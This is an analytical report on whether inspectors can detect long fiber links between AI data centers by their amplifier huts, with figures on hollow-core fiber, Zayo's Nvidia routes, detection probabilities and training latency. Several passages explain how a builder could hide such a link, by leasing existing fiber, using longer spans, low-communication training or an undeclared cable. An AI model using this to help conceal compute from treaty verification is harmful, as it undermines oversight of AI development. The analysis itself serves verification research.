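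A hollow core is wide enough for light to take more than one path through it. Light that strays into a slower path and then returns to the main one arrives late, as an echo. Raising the power strengthens the echo as much as the signal, so only better fiber and splices reduce the interference. Saber and colleagues conclude that this interference is the limiting factor on very long hollow-core routes. It matters less on a single span of 200 km because the echoes have less distance to build up.

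Automated splicing machines now join two hollow-core fibers with an average loss of 0.043 dB. The loss where hollow-core fiber meets solid-core fiber has fallen from about 1.2 dB in early joints to 0.15 dB in the best recent ones, according to *Transition-Aware Routing in Hybrid Hollow-Core/Single-Mode Fiber Networks* (Saber and Jiang, 2026).

Repairs to hollow-core fiber are less certain. A broken cable can let moisture into the core, and operators have little experience with how the fiber ages. Technicians normally find a break by sending a pulse of light down the fiber and timing the light that scatters back, but hollow-core fiber scatters very little. Test instruments made for it work up to about 150 km, so a crew might have to test a 200 km span from both ends if there is no hut in the middle.

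### Why operators might keep the sites

Operators could use better fiber to carry more data rather than to build fewer amplifier sites, as they mostly did with earlier improvements in fiber, amplifiers and receivers.

Sohanpal and colleagues modeled a 1,000 km link to find the span length that carried the most data and the one that used the least energy per bit.

| Fiber | Best span for data | Best span for energy |
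|---|---|---|
| Glass, 0.20 dB/km | 30 km | 46 km |
| Hollow-core, 0.10 dB/km | 60 km | 116 km |
| Hollow-core, 0.05 dB/km | 119 km | 231 km |

The model leaves out the cost of land and huts, so its best glass spans are much shorter than the 80 to 100 km that operators use. Its ratios are therefore more useful than its lengths. At 0.10 dB/km, its best hollow-core spans are 2 to 2.5 times as long as those for glass, so an operator who included the cost of huts might choose hollow-core spans of roughly 160 to 250 km.

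Planners are more cautious so far. The network model in *Transition-Aware Routing* uses a deliberately conservative loss of 0.13 dB/km and gives hollow-core links 100 km spans, compared with 80 km for solid-core fiber. On a 1,100 km route, the longer spans would remove only three of 13 amplifier sites.

Operators may also mix the two fibers for years. *When Less is More* (Tornatore, 2026) finds that upgrading part of a network gives much of the benefit. Replacing 6 to 24% of the total fiber length would let an operator cut its number of small local data centers by up to half. In a partly upgraded network, two links of the same length could have different numbers of amplifier sites.

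### Price and supply

Saber and Jiang estimate that hollow-core fiber for a 5 km link costs $25,000 to $50,000, or $5,000 to $10,000 per kilometer. They say elsewhere that little public data on cable prices exists, so the sums below are rough. The sums are based on that price covering a pair of strands, and would double if it covers only one.

At those prices, a single pair over 200 km would cost $1 to $2 million, about as much as the two small amplifier sites it replaces. With 120 pairs, the fiber alone would cost $120 to $240 million. Fiber for Epoch AI's 4,800 km network would cost $2.9 to $5.8 billion, at least seven times Epoch's estimate for the entire network. A company would be unlikely to spend that much to avoid building 46 huts, but a developer that needed only one pair might find the price reasonable.

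The supply of hollow-core fiber is a tighter limit. Epoch AI's network would use about 1.15 million km of strand. Manufacturers are trying to expand from tens of thousands of kilometers a year to hundreds of thousands, so the network could use up several years of the world's output. Hollow-core fiber scatters so little light backward that one strand can carry traffic both ways, which would halve the requirement. Microsoft has demonstrated 25.6 Tbit/s in each direction over 107.5 km this way. TechRadar's *Chinese researchers send world-record bidirectional data transmission over 626 miles* covers a test that reached 64 Tbit/s over about 1,000 km.

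Existing dark fiber can't be used for a hollow-core link because it has a solid glass core. The link needs new cable along its whole length, or along the hollow-core part of a hybrid span. Hollow-core strands can be as thin as ordinary ones and fit existing ducts, so crews could sometimes pull the cable through without digging a trench, but they would still have to work along the route.

### Hollow-core cable in service

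Microsoft is the largest known user of hollow-core fiber. It bought the manufacturer Lumenisity in 2022 and signed production deals with Corning and Heraeus in 2025. By early 2026 it had more than 1,280 km of the fiber carrying live traffic, with a reported loss of 0.091 dB/km and no failures in the field. It planned to reach 15,000 km by late 2026. If that figure is the total length of individual strands, as is usual in the industry, it would be enough for only six fiber pairs along a 1,100 km route.

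Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses hollow-core fiber at about five to ten sites and says it wants more than it can get. YOFC and China Mobile have commercial hollow-core links in China. Kendall (2026), in *Ten years to scale hollow-core fiber*, describes the Hong Kong operator HKT's 3.2 Tbit/s link between data centers. The article also reports that the analyst firm CRU Group thinks large-scale use is years away because of cost, production and an immature supply chain. The carrier Colt has a live trial between two of its sites in central London, according to Telecompaper's *Colt, partners complete HCF proof of concept on London network*.

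No operator appears to have announced that it closed an amplifier site, or left one out of a new route, because of hollow-core fiber. Most of these links are unlikely to show such a change, because Microsoft and AWS chose the fiber mainly for speed, as light travels about 47% faster through air than through glass. AWS uses it to join data centers within a single "availability zone", a group of sites close enough to work as one, so many of those links may be too short to need an amplifier site even with glass fiber. The 206.5 km trial is the closest to an example, since it ran on a commercial cable at a distance where glass would need two sites. But it was a test of capacity, and YOFC's announcement, as Tom's Hardware reports it, doesn't mention any site that the cable made unnecessary.

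## Existing routes and shared huts

Most long links will keep using glass fiber and amplifier sites for years, so an inspector looking for links between AI sites will find many huts, nearly all belonging to ordinary telephone and internet networks. Because amplifiers boost all traffic alike, a hut shows where a cable runs but little about who uses it.

### How many sites already exist

American carriers had 257,149 km of intercity fiber routes in 1998, which comes to about 3,200 amplifier sites at one per 80 km. That figure is rough because two carriers with cable along the same railway each reported the full distance, and they may or may not have shared huts. Carriers also kept building until the telecom boom ended, and then many merged. Lumen, one of the largest American operators, now owns most of the conduit that Level 3, WilTel and Qwest laid, according to Telecom Ramblings' *Lumen Targets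 AI Fiber Demand With New Build Plans*. A merged company can close duplicate huts or keep them all.

A later map gives a second estimate of about 2,300 sites, assuming one every 80 km. Paul Barford, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, led the mapping project, which charted 113,000 miles (182,000 km) of long-distance internet cable across the continental United States, according to Internet Hall of Fame's *113,000 Miles of Cable Power the U.S. Internet* (2016).

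The map's data allow a slightly better estimate. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) describes them as 540 links between 273 endpoints, with a median length of 167 km. Each link has one fewer site than spans, but rounding up to whole spans adds back about half a span on average, which gives about 2,000 sites. This estimate could be off by hundreds because the map has only straight-line distances for the links that make up a third of its total length.

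Both figures look low compared with what a single company owns. Zayo's *Expansive, Global Network Capabilities* reports more than 2,000 amplifier sites worldwide, and about 88% of Zayo's fiber mileage is in North America. If its sites are spread in the same proportion, Zayo has nearly as many there as the map implies for all American operators combined. This implies that operators often run separate huts along the same corridor. The national total is probably above 3,200, but nobody seems to have published a count.

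### Zayo's program with Nvidia

Few of the sites on AI routes need to be new, as the largest recent program shows. In April 2026, Zayo announced 8,000 miles (12,900 km) of construction for an unnamed "anchor customer". About 3,000 miles are on six new routes, including Atlanta to Ashburn, Virginia, and Columbus to Indianapolis. More than 5,000 miles are overbuilds, in which Zayo adds cable along ten routes it already has.

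In August, Zayo confirmed that the customer was Nvidia. Nvidia is also leasing fiber on eight other Zayo routes. Zayo's chief executive said the company "didn't need to augment the network" on those routes because they already had enough capacity (Fierce Network, *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new 'monster' customer*).

Zayo hasn't published the number of amplifier sites in the program, but it has for a similar route. Zayo announced in 2025 that its 622-mile (1,001 km) cable from Umatilla, Oregon, to Reno, Nevada, has 13 sites of its own, so the spans average about 72 km. The table uses that spacing for all 24 of Nvidia's routes. The lengths of the eight leased routes aren't public, so the table uses the other routes' average of 500 miles as an estimate.

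| Kind of route | Routes | Length | Sites along the way | New sites needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 6 | 4,800 km | about 60 | about 60 |
| Overbuild | 10 | 8,000 km | about 100 | none, in principle |
| Lease of existing fiber | 8 | 6,400 km (assumed) | about 80 | none |

If sites were spaced as they are on other new routes, the figure in the first row would be between 50 and 70. On these estimates, Nvidia's fiber will pass through about 240 sites, and an inspector watching only for new ones would see a quarter of them. The 60 new sites would add about 2% to the national total of 3,200.

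An overbuild needs no new sites because the existing ones are already where the signal needs amplifying. Zayo could still add sites or huts on these routes, but on at least one of the ten, new huts could be misleading. In a federal grant report from June 2025, Zayo planned three new amplifier sites on its existing 822-mile route from Dallas to Atlanta, to help small internet providers reach rural customers. By March 2025 it had secured two of the sites and identified the third. A year later, Dallas to Atlanta appeared on the list of overbuilds for the anchor customer. An inspector who found three new huts on that route in late 2026 could easily attribute them to Nvidia, although Zayo had planned them for rural broadband before it announced the deal.

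Company announcements are also an unreliable guide to where new huts will go. An early version of Zayo's April announcement, released through Business Wire, lists Kansas City to Omaha as the sixth new route. The version on Zayo's website lists Omaha to Chicago instead and gives the same total mileage. Anyone who relied on the early version to search county permits south of Omaha would have been searching the wrong route.

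### Other operators' routes

Few operators publish site counts, and those counts don't always separate new sites from old ones. IEEE ComSoc's *Zayo expands fiber network infrastructure, including new long-haul dark fiber routes* (2023) describes an overbuild from Chicago to Omaha whose new cable "connects 11 ILA sites", which could mean that the cable uses existing huts.

| Route | Type | Length | Amplifier sites | Average span |
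|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umatilla–Reno (Zayo) | new | 1,001 km | 13 | 72 km |
| St. Louis–Tulsa (Light Source) | new | 805 km | 8 | 89 km |
| St. Louis–Indianapolis (Zayo) | new | about 390 km by road | 4 | about 78 km |
| Chicago–Omaha (Zayo) | overbuild | about 750 km by road | 11, probably old | about 63 km |

Lumen's figures are larger and harder to interpret. By August 2025 it had construction under way at 176 amplifier sites, according to Computer Weekly's *‘Soaring’ AI demand accelerates Lumen’s multibillion-dollar network expansion* (2025). Lumen's own text, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Lumen accelerates multibillion dollar network expansion to meet soaring AI demand*, does not make clear whether the sites themselves are new. Telecom Ramblings interprets the figure as referring to new shelters at sites Lumen already had.

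The length of new cable supports that reading. Lumen had laid new cable along about 2,500 route miles (4,000 km) by then, which would need only about 55 sites at 72 km per span. Some of the 176 could have been early work for routes that had no cable yet, but Lumen was mostly pulling cable through conduit it owned or had long-term rights to use.

Overbuilds will probably stay more common than new routes because they pay better. Lumen's finance chief told Fierce Network that the economics of building a new route "stink" and that the company had walked away from several such deals. Lumen is still building a new route from Seattle to Minneapolis because a partner, which it has declined to name, is sharing the cost. That route will need dozens of new or newly leased amplifier sites, and their permits may well carry only Lumen's name.

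### Several users in one building

A hut's owner often rents part of it to others. Many long-distance customers lease dark fiber and run it with their own equipment, so they need space along the route for their amplifiers. Zayo offers them space and power inside its amplifier sites, according to the company's *Diverse Dark Fiber to Power Your Future*. A bank, a phone company and an AI developer could each have a rack in the same 80-square-meter building, behind one fence and on one electricity connection. An outside observer would see the combined power and cooling of all three.

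The Umatilla–Reno route was designed for both public and private users. Zayo advertises it in a press release as "purpose-built for AI and cloud workloads", while the federal government paid for part of it to improve rural internet access. In its June 2026 report on the grant, Zayo lists 193 miles of new cable and two new huts in California, as well as equipment at the amplifier sites that lets rural providers connect without leasing a costly fiber pair to the nearest city. Both descriptions are accurate, so an inspector would classify the two huts as rural broadband or AI infrastructure depending on whether they had only the grant report or only the press release.

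Where a route passes through a town, the carrier can put its amplifiers in a telephone exchange or data center instead of a hut, and a company that leases the fiber can rent space in the same building. A search for isolated huts at regular intervals would miss these sites, and the resulting gap could make one route look like two unconnected ones.

The size of modern cables makes sharing more likely. Zayo's program includes more than 15 million fiber miles over 8,000 route miles, an average of about 1,900 strands along each route mile. A cable of 1,728 strands, which Zayo says is its minimum on popular routes, holds 864 pairs. Epoch AI's hypothetical 6 Pbit/s link would use about 120 of those pairs, so one cable could carry seven such links, or one link and a lot of ordinary traffic.

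Nvidia is paying for only part of this. In *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* (Casper, 2026), a Zayo spokesperson said that Nvidia is a customer with no ownership stake and that the remaining capacity is available to Zayo's other customers. A hut built with Nvidia's commitment in mind could therefore also carry another customer's traffic, such as hospital records.

### More capacity without a new building

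An operator can also add capacity to a decades-old hut by replacing its amplifiers. Multi-rail amplifiers raise the capacity of an old 3 kW hut from about 0.2 to 0.8 Pbit/s using the same amount of power.

Fiber Broadband Association (2025) notes that operators are also refitting older routes with cables that contain more fibers. Level 3 laid as many as a dozen conduits on some routes during the dot-com boom, and some of those conduits are still empty, so crews can pull new cable through without digging a trench. Lumen uses a thinner cable that fits twice as much fiber in the same conduit.

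Newer fiber can carry more data without any change to the huts. Computer Weekly reports that Lumen puts the loss of its new fiber at 0.17 dB/km, compared with 0.22 dB/km for cable from around 2000. Over an 80 km span, the difference is 4 dB, which in theory allows about 160 Gbit/s more on each wavelength. The lower loss could instead allow spans almost a third longer, but a company that already owns the huts has little reason to move them.

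Old huts have limited power, though. A 6 Pbit/s link with multi-rail amplifiers needs about 23 kW of equipment power, nearly eight times what a 3 kW hut can supply. Lighting every pair in a 1,728-strand cable would take about 160 kW, or at least two modern 24-rack huts at every site. Lumen's new shelters have up to three times the power density of its traditional ones, which suggests it expects many of its old huts to have too little power.

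A developer that needs petabits per second will probably have to enlarge the sites on an old route, unless the existing huts are large and half empty. A developer using low-communication training could make do with one fiber pair in an existing hut, and nobody outside would notice.

### What would still change at an old site

Electricity use would rise if the new amplifiers ran alongside the old ones. An older 24-rack hut draws 36 to 58 kW in total. The amplifiers for a 6 Pbit/s link need about 23 kW, but by Meta's figures a typical North American site uses 2.5 to 3 times as much electricity as its equipment, mostly because of cooling. The link would therefore add 56 to 68 kW, at least about as much as the hut already draws. The local utility would see the increase on the meter and might have to install a larger transformer, which would be visible from the road. If the operator only replaced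 old amplifiers with multi-rail ones and stayed within the same power budget, the utility would see no change on the meter.

A site that doubled its consumption would also need more or larger air conditioners and more backup power. Zayo's grant reports describe shelters with four hours of battery power and 24 hours of generator power. Doubling the load would leave less than two hours of battery, so an operator that wanted to keep the same backup time would need more batteries and perhaps a bigger generator.

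The amplifiers would be harder to spot because each site needs only one rack, which would arrive in an ordinary truck. Timing is a better clue. A link carries nothing until every site on it has working amplifiers, so crews would have to visit a dozen or more sites on a 1,100 km route within a few months, and electricity use would step up at all of them at about the same time. An inspector with utility data from the whole route could see that pattern, but could not use it to tell AI traffic from a phone company's upgrade.

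Permits cover the building and its surroundings, so replacing equipment indoors normally leaves no zoning record. A second hut, a larger generator or a taller fence usually needs a permit amendment, as the second hut in Bonner County did. Enlarged sites are therefore almost as informative as new ones, if someone is already watching the county.

### From a hut to a link between AI sites

New and enlarged sites therefore provide most of the evidence that huts can offer. An unchanged site among several thousand is nearly worthless as evidence of an AI link, while a new one at least shows that somebody expected enough traffic to pay for it. In the Nvidia program, this reduces the number of sites worth examining from about 240 to 60, plus any old sites that Zayo has to enlarge.

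An observer can't identify a route's customer from its huts. Zayo kept Nvidia's name out of its announcement for about four months, while crews were starting work on many of its routes. Hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, several of which also train AI models) and carriers bought 95% of Zayo's long-haul fiber in 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI*, a partly AI-written article that draws on Zayo's customer data. But these purchases don't show what a new route is for, because a hyperscaler might use it for training, for answering users' questions or for copying backups between regions.

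Knowing the customer doesn't identify the sites at the ends of the link, either. Zayo has not published which data centers Nvidia's fiber will connect, and it says the expansion will also serve AI developers and "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips. Nvidia might use the capacity for its own computing or help its customers use it. An inspector could list the large data centers near the cities at each end of a route, but on a route like Atlanta to Ashburn that list would be long.

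Zayo offers to extend its long-distance fiber directly to a customer's building. A short cable built in the same months as the huts, running from the main route to a new AI data center, would be much stronger evidence of a link than the huts alone. It would not show which distant site the data center was exchanging data with, but the operator's lease records would, because the operator has to know which strands a customer holds and where they end. To find out whether the two sites were training one model, inspectors would need evidence from inside the data centers.

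## Whether long links are easier to detect than short ones

A long link is easier to detect than a short one only if its length requires extra construction, which mainly means amplifier sites. How much these sites add to the evidence left by the cable itself depends on whether the route is new. The table compares an 80 km link with a 500 km link.

| Link | Evidence from the cable | What amplifier sites add |
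|---|---|---|
| Short, new route | 80 km of digging, with permits, contracts and crews | Nothing |
| Long, new route | 500 km of digging, usually through more counties | Four to six new sites, each with land, a building and a power connection |
| Short, existing route | Perhaps only a short spur to each data center | Nothing |
| Long, existing route | Perhaps only a short spur to each data center | Nothing new, unless old sites need more power or another hut |

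Amplifier sites clearly help an inspector only when the link is both long and new. On an existing long route, they help only if the link is large enough to force an upgrade.

Digging can reveal a short link that has no huts. In September 2020, Indian officials said that Chinese troops were laying fiber-optic cable near Pangong Tso, a lake on the disputed Himalayan border. According to Dawn's *India says China laying cables to bolster communications at border flashpoint* (2020), satellite images had shown unusual lines in the desert sand, which Indian experts judged to be cables in trenches. The officials gave no length for the cable, but the front was about 70 km long, a distance fiber can span without an amplifier site.

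China denied laying the cables, according to Military Periscope's *Government Denies Installing Fiber-Optic Cables On Disputed Border* (2020). Even if the officials were right, a trench there would have been unusually easy to spot. Thousands of troops faced each other, so analysts were already watching the ground, and disturbed sand in a bare desert is easier to see than a filled trench beside a busy highway.

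### The chance of noticing at least one site

Suppose a new route needs *n* amplifier sites, and an inspector notices each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The inspector misses any given site with probability 1 − *p* and misses all of them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Therefore:

**chance of noticing at least one site = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>**

The table uses 80 km spans. The main column uses *p* = 0.2, a purely illustrative value, and the columns on either side show how much the results depend on it.

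| Cable length | New sites | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 150 km | 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 500 km | 6 | 26% | 74% | 98% |
| 1,000 km | 12 | 46% | 93% | over 99% |

An inspector with a 20% chance of noticing each hut would still be very likely to notice at least one on a 1,000 km route.

Noticing one hut isn't enough to show where the cable goes. The chance of noticing at least two huts is 34% on a 500 km link and 73% on a 1,000 km link. The chance of noticing at least three is 10% at 500 km and 44% at 1,000 km. In practice the inspector would do better than these figures, since finding one hut is a reason to search hard for others 80 to 100 km away in both directions.

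Huts also make a difference only if the inspector missed the digging. If the inspector had a 90% chance of spotting 500 km of digging, six huts with *p* = 0.2 would raise the chance of detecting the link to 97%. If that chance were only 30%, the huts would raise it to 82%. They are therefore most useful where the digging is hard to see or finished before anybody was looking, because a hut stands for decades after the trench is filled in and grown over.

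The huts' long life helps an inspector only if there is time to find them. A 2% chance per year of noticing a given hut becomes about 20% over 11 years. Over a 100-day training run like the one in Epoch AI's example, the chance is about 0.5% for a given hut and 6% for at least one of twelve. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for warnings that are reliable and that arrive before a country gains a meaningful advantage from breaking the rules. To meet that standard, inspectors would have to find the huts during construction or soon afterward.

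### What verification studies say about *p*

No published study seems to have measured *p*, or any other detection rate for links between AI sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Five would restrict bandwidth or latency. To find hidden computing capacity, the proposals rely on satellites, aircraft, electricity use, geophysical sensing, signals intelligence, whistleblowers, human intelligence and tracking where researchers work. Signals intelligence might turn up a link, but none of these methods involves looking for fiber routes or amplifier huts.

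Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods, and their list of violations includes data centers that exceed a networking limit. These methods could reveal such a data center, for example through an inspection, but none involves looking for cables between sites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification, including devices that intercept data moving between chips. They treat satellite images and open-source information, the main ways to find a hut from outside, as supplements to those layers. Transformer argues that fiber projects would be easy to track because of their size, but cites no detection rate.

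The closest measurements come from searches for data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for them in satellite images. It recognized every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Even a full modern hut draws only about 0.3 megawatts.

Clymer's program wasn't looking for huts, and huts have a regular spacing that data centers lack, so the result doesn't translate directly into a value of *p*, but it is a reason not to assume a high one. Small buildings are also hard to identify in electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady load of 100 kilowatts is ordinary for a mid-size commercial customer, of which the United States has millions.

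Checking a search against Zayo's numbered sites in Texas would give a first estimate of *p*.

### Sites that stay hidden together

The formula assumes that missing one site doesn't change the chance of missing the next. In practice one company usually builds the whole chain, often with the same contractor, building type and subsidiary's name on the forms. The sites may also fall under the same disclosure rules. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* explains that state and local laws vary, so the public can see only some of the construction records. Where a government publishes none, every site in its jurisdiction is missing from the public record.

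The effect can be large even if the average *p* doesn't change. In each case below, an inspector has a 20% chance of noticing a site chosen at random.

| How visibility varies between routes | 1 site | 6 sites | 12 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every site has a 20% chance, independently | 20% | 74% | 93% |
| Half of routes have 40% per site, and the other half are invisible | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| One route in five is fully visible, and the rest are invisible | 20% | 20% | 20% |

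If half of all routes are hidden, extra length cannot raise the chance of detecting a link above 50%. If each route is either fully visible or fully hidden, a 1,000 km link is no easier to detect than a 150 km one.

American routes built by private companies are probably close to the independent case, at least for permits. Twelve sites on a 1,000 km route would usually lie in about a dozen counties, each with its own forms and name for a hut. A search that fails in DeKalb County because officials filed the huts under "Cell tower" might succeed in the next county. A government that built a secret link on its own land could hide all twelve sites with one decision, so distance helps least in the case that is more worrying for a treaty.

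An inspector who has found one hut can use a shared company name, contractor or unusual building design to find the others. Such correlation between huts lowers the chance of finding any at all, but raises the number an inspector is likely to find after the first.

A different kind of evidence can improve detection more than additional huts. Baker and colleagues made their six layers largely independent so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose half of all routes are invisible to a search of permits and satellite images. Doubling the sites from six to twelve would raise the chance of detection by only two percentage points. Adding an unrelated source with a 30% chance of success, such as a whistleblower, would raise it from 50% to 65%.

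### When a noticed hut means nothing

Most new huts serve ordinary networks, so the inspector also has to allow for false alarms. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of evidence, shows how much a noticed hut should count. Suppose an inspector suspects a secret link between two data centers 500 km apart, and makes these assumptions:

- Before the search, the inspector thinks there is a 5% chance that the link exists.
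- If it exists, it runs on a new route with six sites, and the inspector notices each with a probability of 0.2.
- Whether or not it exists, there is a 30% chance that the inspector notices a new hut that some telephone or internet company has built in the same corridor.

If the link exists, the inspector notices at least one new hut of either kind with a probability of 1 − (0.26 × 0.7), or 82%. If it doesn't, the probability is 30%. After noticing a hut, the inspector should therefore put the chance of a secret link at:

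**(0.05 × 0.82) / (0.05 × 0.82 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 13%**

If the inspector finds a new hut, the probability of a link between AI sites more than doubles from 5%, but about seven out of eight such alarms would still be false. If the inspector finds no new hut, the probability falls to 1.4%.

A longer link does not necessarily produce stronger evidence, because its corridor also has more room for ordinary huts. Doubling the corridor to 1,000 km raises the chance of noticing an ordinary hut from 30% to 51%. The table repeats the calculation for 1,000 km and for two complications.

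| Situation | Chance of a link if the inspector notices a hut | Chance of a link if not |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km, new route | 13% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 km, new route | 9% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 km, but half of secret routes are invisible | 7% | 2.6% |
| 500 km, but half of secret links would use existing huts | 9% | 3.2% |

Under these assumptions, a noticed hut is weaker evidence on the longer route, because an inspector was more likely to find one there anyway. Length helps when the inspector finds no huts. Finding none along a 1,000 km corridor is good evidence that nobody has built a new link there, but finding none along 80 km is not evidence either way, since a link that short needs no huts. The evidence from the longer corridor weakens quickly if the builder could have hidden the whole route or used existing huts.

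An inspector could improve on these figures by finding several evenly spaced huts with the same owner. That would be strong evidence of a long new cable, though not of who was using it.

Measurements at the data centers can be far more informative. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a power meter outside the operator's control can detect the regular cycle of training steps in a facility's electricity use. Over a day of observation, the best hiding strategy escaped detection in 13% of runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If the initial probability of training were the same 5%, an alarm would raise it to about 98%.

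That figure is too high for a facility that runs other work with a similar cycle, since that work can also trigger the meter. An alarm also applies to only one facility and doesn't identify other sites helping to train the model. Still, the meter has known error rates, which nobody has for huts.

### More sites, more people

The best argument for long links being easier to detect is that they need more sites, and so more people come into contact with them. Each new site involves a landowner, a planning office, an electricity company, a construction crew and some neighbors, and a builder who wants secrecy needs all of them to stay quiet. The outer wall of the site planned for Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, would be 143 feet (44 m) from a house. AECOM expects a technician to visit about once a month in a pickup truck, so a route with twelve such sites would need about 144 visits a year.

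Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices a violation requires and how loyal they are. By that measure, a long new link is riskier to hide than a short one because it involves more people, but few of them would know anything worth reporting. A planner or crane operator knows that a hut exists, and even a technician may know only which rack belongs to which customer. The staff who assign the fiber strands and the engineers at the data centers are much more likely to know what the link is for, but a short link needs them too.

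Electricity connections have a similar limit. Twelve sites need twelve connections, possibly from several utilities, so a builder can't rely on one company to keep quiet. But each utility sees an ordinary commercial load, and somebody would have to combine the records to see the pattern along the route.

### How the advantage disappears

A builder can make a long link almost as hard to detect as a short one by leasing fiber on an existing route. In the formula, *n* counts only new sites, so a 1,000 km link through a dozen existing huts has *n* = 0, the same as an 80 km link.

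Longer spans reduce the number of sites, *n*, on new routes as well. If hollow-core fiber allowed spans of 200 km, a 500 km link would need two sites instead of six, and the chance of noticing at least one would fall from 74% to 36%. At 1,000 km it would fall from 93% to 59%. Hollow-core fiber is still too scarce for large links of that length, so the problem is limited for now, but a rule written today might have to last for decades.

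Huts also stand in and around cities, so a hut is not a reliable sign that a link is long. The Stone Mountain site is in a large metropolitan area, where an inspector would expect many data centers. A new hut there might be part of a cable to another state or of a network entirely within Georgia. AECOM plans to keep some of the trees and add planting around the wall, which would make the huts harder to see from the road, though not from above.

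Changes in training methods could push more links onto existing routes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research suggesting that large-scale training can now run on about a hundredth of the bandwidth between sites, and warns that the largest training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. A developer that needed so little capacity could lease it on an existing cable, so there would be no new huts for an inspector to find.

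Traffic measurements inside a data center can better tolerate a drop in communication between machines. MIRI's 2026 prototype of an interconnect limit ran on two machines with two GPUs each. Ordinary training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between them, roughly 100,000 times the 10 or so kilobytes per second sent when answering users' questions. Low-communication training cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the mechanism still withstood this attempt to evade it.

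The test was very small, and the mechanism depends on the operator's cooperation. The operator has to install the monitoring software and confirm that it covers every link between the machines. If there were an undeclared cable, that confirmation would be false, and the software could not monitor the cable's traffic. Outside evidence would help in that case, even if it were as weak as a new hut in the right place, because it would give inspectors a reason to ask the operator where the cable goes.

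## What amplifier sites imply for minimum-distance rules

No published treaty draft or paper appears to set a minimum distance between AI sites, so the rule is hypothetical. The closest provision is the definition of a networked cluster in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which treats chips as one group if they are "physically co-located" but does not specify how close they must be. Article II of a related draft, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same definition, and its only example of co-location is three servers in one building.

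If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies does not require AI sites to be far from cities, a rule rejected in the notes to its draft partly because a government could probably shut down a data center without much harm to people nearby. The draft would also move small groups of chips into larger, monitored data centers. A minimum distance makes more sense in an agreement that caps the size of each site, because that agreement has to stop developers from splitting a large site into several small ones.

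A minimum-distance rule could aim to slow joint training by making sites wait longer for each other's results, or to make links visible by making them long enough to need amplifier sites.

### Does distance slow training?

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometer of glass fiber, so a round trip over 1,000 km of cable takes 10 milliseconds. A training step in Epoch AI's 23-site example takes about five seconds, so one such round trip would add 0.2%. Distance is a serious obstacle only if the sites must wait for many round trips, one after another, in every step.

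The table shows how long a cable would have to be to add 10% to a five-second step, assuming the chips sit idle while they wait.

| Consecutive round trips per step | Cable length that adds 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 km |
| 10 | 5,000 km |
| 100 | 500 km |
| 1,000 | 50 km |

The first distance is longer than the Earth's circumference. Developers decide how many round trips each step needs, so a minimum-distance rule would mostly penalize those with badly designed software.

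Nvidia tested a well-designed version in a 2025 release of its training software. Engineers trained a language model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Chicago, then repeated the job with half the GPUs in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run was more than 96% as fast as the original.

The software first combined the gradients inside each data center, so only one set had to cross the long link. It also divided the exchange into small pieces and sent them while the GPUs were still computing, which hid most of the delay. The measured round trip was 21 milliseconds, about twice what a straight cable would give. The cable route was probably much longer than the straight line, and network equipment would also have added some delay.

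Nvidia sells the equipment for such runs, and 3,072 GPUs is a small cluster by current standards. But the number of GPUs has little effect on the delay, and a larger model would need more bandwidth rather than a shorter link.

A simulation from the fiber maker Corning gives a far more pessimistic result. In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) simulated two data centers training a 175-billion-parameter model on 8,192 GPUs. With H100s, training took about 26 times as long over 1,000 km of glass fiber as over 0.3 km. The ratio was about 17 with hollow-core fiber, and about 4 with the older, slower A100 GPUs. The researchers conclude that the best distance is 10 to 100 km.

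A 26-fold slowdown means that the GPUs spend 25 times as long waiting as computing. If each step took one second of computing, the wait would equal about 2,500 consecutive round trips of 10 milliseconds. The simulation synchronizes the gradients layer by layer, in many separate exchanges, and doubling the link's capacity in a smaller configuration improved the overlap between computing and communication by at most 0.66%. The simulation is therefore a good estimate of how much distance slows software that exchanges small messages and waits for them. Nvidia's run shows that developers can avoid most of that waiting.

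Longer links also require more memory in the network's switches. When a link becomes congested, the sender keeps transmitting until a signal crosses the fiber, and the switches must store the data that arrives in the meantime. Haim (2026), in *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment*, explains that WhiteFiber's 83 km cluster uses switches with unusually large memory for this reason. The link has since reached 136 Tbit/s, so it carries about 14 gigabytes during one round trip. At 1,000 km the figure would be 170 gigabytes, and for a 6 Pbit/s link of that length it would be 7.5 terabytes. A developer could buy that much memory, though not in an ordinary switch.

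Haim, who works for the network's supplier, says training across the two sites ran at close to single-site speed, even with the methods that communicate most, but doesn't give the percentages in the text.

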